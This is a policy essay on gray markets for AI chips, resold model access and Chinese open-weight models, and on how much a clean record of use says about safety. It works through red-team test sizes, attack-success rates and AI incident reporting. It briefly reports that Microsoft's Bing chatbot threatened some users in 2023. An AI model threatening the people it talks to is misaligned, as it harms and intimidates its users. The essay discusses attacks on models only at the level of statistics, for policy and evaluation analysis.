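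The developer that publishes is also likely to be the one most optimistic about the risk. Suppose ten labs have each built a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Labs that relied on the same tests would tend to make the same mistakes, which would bring the figure closer to 10%, but one careless lab could push it up again. CNAS raises a related problem with any line that Beijing draws, which is that nobody can yet measure dangerous abilities reliably, and an open model that passes a badly drawn line spreads worldwide.

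Defenders of the exemption can answer that it covers models that are already available, as GLM-5.2 was regardless of American law. This argument is good for existing copies but weak for new releases. The 2025 framework treated both the same way, so an American developer could have published a model that it would have needed a license to sell privately to one customer in India.

A government can exempt models that are already public and review each new release. China's draft seems to do this, since it provides a simplified license for open-source exports. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) had expected such a system in August. Developers could publish basic models freely, the strongest models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. They write that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published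 weights.

A Tech Policy Press article argues for something similar in America. It agrees that banning open models is a terrible idea but says their developers, like developers of closed models, should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. The usual objection is that American limits would just send the world to Chinese models. *AI, America, China and Technological Power*, also in Just Security, made this case in August against shutting down American open-weight development. The objection is weaker if Beijing reviews its own companies' releases, but it still applies because Beijing might approve models that Washington would block.

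### Other countries' independence

Many governments and companies chose open Chinese models to avoid depending on American suppliers. Lawfare reported that after the Fable shutdown even Palantir, an American defense contractor, advised its customers abroad to use open weights so that they could "control their fate". October's draft was awkward for all of them. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes it as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open models and considers what that would mean for countries that want their own AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) takes a calmer view, arguing that Beijing is showing it could cut off the supply but is not doing so.

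Beijing had been moving toward limits for months. In early July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. Days later, at a conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for laws and monitoring to keep AI secure.

Countries can keep the weights they have already downloaded, but Sharma argues that they do not have the next release. She compares this with Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied much of the world's telecom equipment on cheap state credit. Removing Chinese equipment from rural American networks has turned out to cost almost $5 billion and is still unfinished.

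The comparison is weaker for models, as Sharma partly concedes, because switching models is much cheaper than replacing a phone network. A ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter can still switch suppliers. She worries more about the chips, cloud services and training that surround the model. A country that buys all of these from one supplier will find it harder to leave, even if the model itself was free. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

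Some countries spread the risk. Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately mix American and Chinese base models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones, built at least partly on models from the French company Mistral. All of these projects still depend on other developers continuing to publish their models.

### What wide use says about safety

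Advocates of open models sometimes point to how many people use Chinese ones as a sign that the dangers are exaggerated. Price explains much of that use. *Model Panic*, a commentary from the American free-market think tank R Street, reports that GLM-5.2 performed within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. AISI's tests showed a larger gap in hacking, but for many jobs a buyer would hardly notice the difference between the models.

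A sensible buyer could choose the cheaper model knowing that it was less safe. Suppose an American model costs $1 per task and a Chinese one 20 cents, and one task in 10,000 contains a hidden attack. By CAISI's figures, the attack succeeds 37% of the time against the Chinese model and 4% against the American one. The Chinese model is still the better deal unless a successful attack costs the buyer more than about $24,000. The prices and the frequency of attacks are invented for illustration.

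Buyers also don't count harm to other people. If a fraudster uses the same weights to rob a pensioner, the company that saved 80 cents per task loses nothing, so its choice isn't evidence about fraud. Widespread use is better evidence about harms that users would notice. If Chinese models routinely lost their users' data or wrecked their software, many customers would leave, whatever the price. Slow or hidden harms wouldn't drive them away. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did, but a programmer who uses the model only to write code might never see one.

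Sharma notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which China used a backdoor in Huawei's equipment to spy, even though networks all over the world have used the equipment for years. Since many governments were looking, this is some evidence against the risk, but it is weaker than it would be for an ordinary defect because a spy agency would hide a backdoor and might save it for a war.

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) reasons that the Chinese government did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since it could have stopped their release. Beijing's tolerance of these models is stronger evidence about safety than its indifference to Claude resellers, because hackers could also use the models against Chinese companies. But Webster also lists what China gained from the releases, including prestige, cloud customers, investment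 in its start-ups, and pressure on American rivals' prices. Officials might have accepted considerable risk in return.

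## What the cases show when compared

The table compares the cases, with separate rows for Western and Chinese model weights because different parties tolerated the use of each.

| Case | Who tolerated the market | What people counted | Who counted, and their stake | Argument they drew | After the rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore betting | Police and prosecutors, who rarely pursued bettors | Money bet illegally | The casino industry's trade group, which wanted legal betting | Regulation, later danger | Legal betting soared, illegal betting also grew, and bettors' finances worsened |
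| Vaping cartridges | The FDA, for unauthorized nicotine vapes; nobody officially, for THC | Hospital patients and deaths | The CDC, with nothing to sell | Danger, then regulation | States with recreational cannabis shops had about a fifth as many cases per person as states that banned cannabis |
| Encryption exports | Most foreign governments | Foreign encryption products | Researchers with some funding from opponents of the controls | Futility | Use grew slowly for years, then encryption blocked many more police wiretaps |
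| AI chips | Beijing and, allegedly, some American officials | Smuggled chips | Research groups, one of which favors the controls | Danger and futility | Smuggling seemed to ease when Washington lifted the H20 ban, but Beijing then blocked legal purchases |
| Resold American models | Beijing | Chinese labs' exchanges with Claude | Anthropic, which competes with those labs | Danger | Resellers kept selling after Anthropic tightened its rules |
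| Western model weights | Meta, for the leaked LLaMA | Abuse images and scores on hacking tests | A British charity and government testers | Harmlessness and danger | Meta began publishing weights, and nobody had tracked misuse of the leaked ones |
| Chinese open weights | Beijing, and Western governments outside their own offices | Downloads, traffic and jailbreaks | Hosting platforms and an American government office | Futility and danger | Italy's ban covered DeepSeek's chatbot but not downloaded models |

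Most of the counts in these cases measure trade rather than harm. The main figures cover money in betting, products in encryption, hardware in chips, and requests in resold models. Using them as proof of harm or safety requires a further argument linking the amount of trade to its effects. The CDC and the Internet Watch Foundation counted harm directly, and neither sells the product it studied or a competing one.

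The last column has little in it. Betting is the only case where economists could track the same places before and after a legal change, because states legalized at different times. For chips, Washington and Beijing changed their rules within months of each other and in opposite directions. Readers therefore usually have to judge a gray market's record without a good comparison, and five questions help.

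### How much use was there?

Suppose people have used a technology 10,000 times and nobody has been harmed. If each use independently has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)^10,000, or about e^(−10,000*p*). That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, so by the usual 95% standard the record is consistent with a harm rate as high as that.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a technology that has been used *n* times without a harmful event could still have a harm rate as high as 3/*n*. After 10,000 such uses, the rate could be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 harmful events if the technology spread to 100 million uses. This is an upper limit, not a forecast, because the clean record is also consistent with a rate of zero.

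Independence is a strong assumption. If 100 programmers account for all 10,000 uses, and the danger depends more on who is asking than on the request, the record effectively covers only 100 cases. It would then be consistent with up to 3% of users being dangerous. Contaminated cartridges also violate the assumption, because one bad batch can injure many people at once.

A clean record is evidence of safety only if the harm would have shown up by now. Claude Fable 5's record failed this test in June 2026, when the model had been public for three days. Unauthorized nicotine vapes pass it for sudden lung failure. In the 2025 school survey, roughly 900,000 students had recently vaped and used Geek Bar. If the brand had put one in 1,000 of them in hospital with sudden lung failure, doctors would have seen about 900 cases. The vapes' record is not evidence about damage that takes 20 years to appear.

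A clean record can be strong evidence against a common harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the calculation for red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without giving one. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is more than large enough for such a test.

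Kaur then asks how much 520 clean answers should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thinks a model is equally likely to misbehave at a certain rate or at half that rate. By Kaur's formula, if the higher rate is 1 in 100, the clean answers cut the person's confidence in that rate from 50% to 7%. If it is 1 in 1,000, confidence falls only to 44%, and at 1 in 100,000 it barely changes.

For rare harms, one well-documented incident is stronger evidence than a long period without any. If the higher rate is 1 in 100,000, a single harmful answer in 520 would raise belief in that rate from 50% to 67%. If it is 1 in 100, the same result would favor the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five harmful answers.

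### How much of the harm would anyone notice?

The rule of three assumes that somebody would have seen every harmful event. Suppose instead that a technology causes an average of three serious incidents a year, and each has a 25% chance of being found and traced to the technology. Investigators would then find an average of 0.75 incidents a year. If incidents happen at random, the chance that investigators find none in a given year is e^(−0.75), or about 47%.

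If someone thinks it equally likely that the technology causes three incidents a year or none, one silent year should lower their probability that it is dangerous from 50% to 32%. A silent year has a 47% chance if the technology is dangerous and a 100% chance if it is harmless, so the updated probability is 0.47 / (0.47 + 1).

| Chance of finding each incident | Chance of a silent year | Belief in danger after it, starting from 50% | Silent years needed to reach 5% |
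|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 43% | about 10 |
| 25% | 47% | 32% | about 4 |
| 80% | 9% | 8% | a little over 1 |

The 25% figure is also the middle value Epoch AI used for chip smuggling. Nobody has measured the rate for AI misuse, so any row of the table could be right.

Lung injuries from vaping come to light because people who can't breathe go to hospital, but an attack using the FREAK flaw in web encryption would have left little trace.

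Counts of AI incidents are hard to interpret for the same reason. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It calls these figures severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law sets a high bar for reporting. That is probably right, but underreporting also makes the trend less reliable. If monitors found 10% of incidents in 2023 and 25% in 2025, the true totals would be 1,490 and 1,448, and incidents would not have increased. A real increase is much more likely because the number of AI users has grown enormously, but the recorded figures can't show its size.

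Reporting laws will not fix this soon. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on leading AI developers, mostly require reports only after someone is harmed. Under SB 53, a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may see its model help a customer with a weapon and never learn what the customer did next. The paper proposes reporting before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself.

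### Are today's users like tomorrow's?

Whether a gray market passes this test depends on what someone wants to predict. The behavior of Chinese programmers who buy Claude from resellers is a fair guide to how other Chinese programmers would behave, but not to how terrorists would.

Suppose one person in ten million would use a model to attempt a mass killing. A gray market of 100,000 users has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a lawful market of 100 million would include about ten. The gray market's record will almost certainly be clean, and it would mislead people about the risk in a lawful market even if nothing had been hidden.

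Offshore betting was a poor guide to licensed betting for a more ordinary reason. Its customers were mostly committed gamblers, while many of the licensed sites' customers were beginners. A survey of offshore customers could hardly have shown how widely available phone apps would affect people who had never placed a bet.

The bias can also make a technology look worse than it is. People who want to hide have an extra reason to use resellers, and British security officials say some hackers do. A count of crimes among resellers' customers would therefore overstate the harm to expect from lawful sales to the general public.

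### Did the product do the harm, or the supply?

The vaping investigators could attribute the lung injuries to the illicit THC supply because the evidence from patients' lungs, nicotine products and states with legal cannabis shops all pointed to it. On a small scale, the German study of resold AI models similarly traced wrong medical answers to the resale rather than to Google's model.

British reports of AI-assisted hacking in late 2026 don't separate attacks that used open models from attacks that used resold access. Advocates of limits on open weights and advocates of a crackdown on resellers can therefore cite them equally well.

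In some cases the harm clearly comes from the product or its use rather than from the illegal market. A smuggled H100 does the same calculations as a lawful one, so any harm comes from what the buyer does with it. Legalizing the sale would remove the smugglers but leave that harm in place. Betting was similar, since people lost their savings on the licensed product itself.

### Is it still the same product?

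Past experience with a gray-market product is good evidence about the current product only if the product hasn't changed. Dealers changed the recipe for illicit THC cartridges within a year, and developers replace AI models every few months.

People often pool the records of old and new versions without noticing. If an older model has had 100 million clean uses and its successor 10,000, the combined record looks very safe, but by the rule of three the successor's harm rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. The older record is evidence about the successor only to the extent that the two models can do the same things, and developers release a new model because it can do more.

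A published file of weights doesn't change, so a copy of LLaMA downloaded in 2023 is the same today. But people keep building new tools around old weights. A model that was harmless as a chatbot may be less so inside a program that scans thousands of company networks and tries to exploit each known flaw.

### Rare disasters

The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in January 1986. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) write in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Nine clean flights alone are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate up to about 28% per flight. Adding the 15 flights that other shuttles had made lowers the limit to about 12%. The fleet eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1.5%. The early flights could not have shown that the shuttle was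 safe, and the engineers' knowledge of how its rubber seals behaved in cold weather was far better evidence about its safety.

Rarer disasters take more clean uses to rule out. Ruling out a catastrophe that happens once in 100 million uses would take about 300 million clean uses, all of them monitored. Kaur finds a similar limit for laboratory tests. If the suspected harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, then even a test of 100,000 prompts that finds no harm can't halve the odds that the true rate is the suspected rate rather than half that rate.

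This reasoning has a serious flaw as a defense of a ban. No record can rule out a small enough risk, so the same argument would also justify banning spreadsheets or library books. Defenders of a ban need a reason to single out a technology, such as a plausible way for it to cause the disaster, tests showing that it can do a step that used to be hard, or harm already caused by similar products.

### What would count against the restriction?

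A defender of a restriction should be able to name evidence that would change their mind. But in 1996 the Clinton administration suspended the foreign availability test for encryption, after which no evidence from critics would oblige the government to reconsider.

Useful answers are possible for most of the current restrictions:

- For the chip controls, Chinese-made chips that match Nvidia's in quantity and quality, or smuggled chips that sell at the ordinary price.
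- For Anthropic's ban on China, evidence that resellers already reach nearly everyone who would buy openly, and that the ban has not slowed the copying of Claude.
- For limits on publishing weights, tests in which people with the new model do no better at a dangerous task than people with the models already available.
- For the FDA's rules on vapes, injury rates per user that are no higher for unauthorized products than for authorized ones.

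Regulators also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, or no evidence can ever be enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, whereas aviation has a standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, proving that rate from flight records alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure. Aviation regulators rely instead on tests of individual parts and analysis of how several could fail together. A government could likewise lift a restriction on AI if it understood why the feared harm could not happen, without waiting decades for a clean record.

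The precautionary principle, which *Regulating AI* (2026) offers as an alternative to managing risks after release, puts the burden entirely on a technology's promoters to justify spreading it. That is sensible for a product that could do irreversible damage, but restrictions can do damage too. If the principle had applied to the 40-bit encryption rule, the government would have had to show that weakening browsers was safe, and 15 years later it proved unsafe.

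### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying the state's approach had to follow empirical evidence. Their reasoning resembles the harmlessness argument, and researchers have debated it since.

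Casper and colleagues object to making regulators wait for a lot of evidence, though not to evidence itself. They argue that the existing evidence is lopsided, because researchers find familiar, easily measured harms first, and because companies hold much of the information and can keep it to themselves. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem without ever publishing a report on what had gone wrong.

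Calls for more evidence have also been compared with the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is fair as a warning about motives but weaker on the merits, because by 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the industry's allies were denying it. There is no comparable body of evidence for AI-assisted mass killings.

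Their best argument rests on a distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as which models they may release. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. A lack of evidence may be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

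They expect critics to object that the measures would burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. They answer that the largest companies had already promised to do much of this, and that if the new information persuades legislators to go further, evidence-based policy is working as intended. The second answer is convincing. The first is less convincing for smaller companies, though thresholds based on cost or computing power would exempt most of them.

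Gray markets show a bigger gap in the proposal. Process rules produce evidence about suppliers who comply with them, but not about unregistered resellers or people who run a downloaded model at home. To track those, a government needs incident counts from hospitals, police and hacked companies.

Casper and colleagues directed part of their criticism at a 2024 article by Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, which said "highly committal" policies should have to meet a high standard of evidence. They called its proposed milestones too vague to act on and reported that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. A July 2025 revision of the article listed company ties.

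By then Bommasani had also helped write the study that Newsom requested at the time of the veto. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators should count historical comparisons, simulations and tests in which people attack a system as evidence, along with observed harm. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. They recommend more disclosure by developers, outside assessments, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm, most of which are also on Casper's list.

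The two camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest, since both want rules that generate evidence and both leave room for delaying the most restrictive measures. They still differ on how strong a forecast must be to justify such a measure. The nuclear example is easier to judge than most because the prediction follows from well-tested physics. The FBI's 1990s forecast about encryption had no comparable theory behind it and was only partly right. Predictions about AI misuse are somewhere in between, since testers can measure what a model does but not how many people will want to do harm with it.

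Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, add that companies benefit from describing the science as immature. In its 2024 response on SB 1047, Anthropic said the "nascency" of AI testing was a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early, and OpenAI had called such testing nascent the year before. These statements made voluntary commitments look like the responsible choice. But the claim was also true, and Bommasani and colleagues, who were not opposing a bill, said the same about the science of evaluation a year later.

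If companies were swamping regulators with self-serving research, their comments to federal agencies should show it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used a language model to extract every citation from 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, then sorted the sources by type. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Every group cited itself, and a small cluster of organizations accounted for over half of all self-citations.

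This counts against only one version of the worry about industry capture. Comments are the most public way to influence a rule, but companies can also fund the research that a university then cites. Counting citations doesn't measure the quality of the sources.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton doubt that present evidence justifies government restrictions on model releases. Their essay in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes the drawbacks of such restrictions and argues for resilience, meaning defenses that work wherever an attack comes from. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they also wrote for the institute, makes reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. The gray-market cases give their argument some support, because resilience doesn't depend on controlling the supply. Security updates, for example,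 protect a company whether the attacker used a leaked model or a resold one. Resilience works less well against harms that spread faster than anyone can respond, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

*Radical Optionality* takes a position between these. It argues that because AI may transform society within ten years, in ways that are deeply uncertain, governments should now build the capacity to act without yet deciding what to do. This approach doesn't depend on either forecast, but it costs money, and a government that can intervene may be tempted to do so early.

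These positions leave open who should decide when the evidence is good enough. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that there is no established process for reaching scientific agreement on AI policy, and wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to create one. His model is the UN's climate panel, whose scientists debate until they agree or, if they can't, report the disagreement on a fixed scale of likelihoods. He accepts that the AI industry pays for much of the conference and sends many of its attendees, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. That seems optimistic, but even an imperfect panel would be useful if it published a range for something like the share of AI-assisted attacks that investigators detect, because each side now picks its own.
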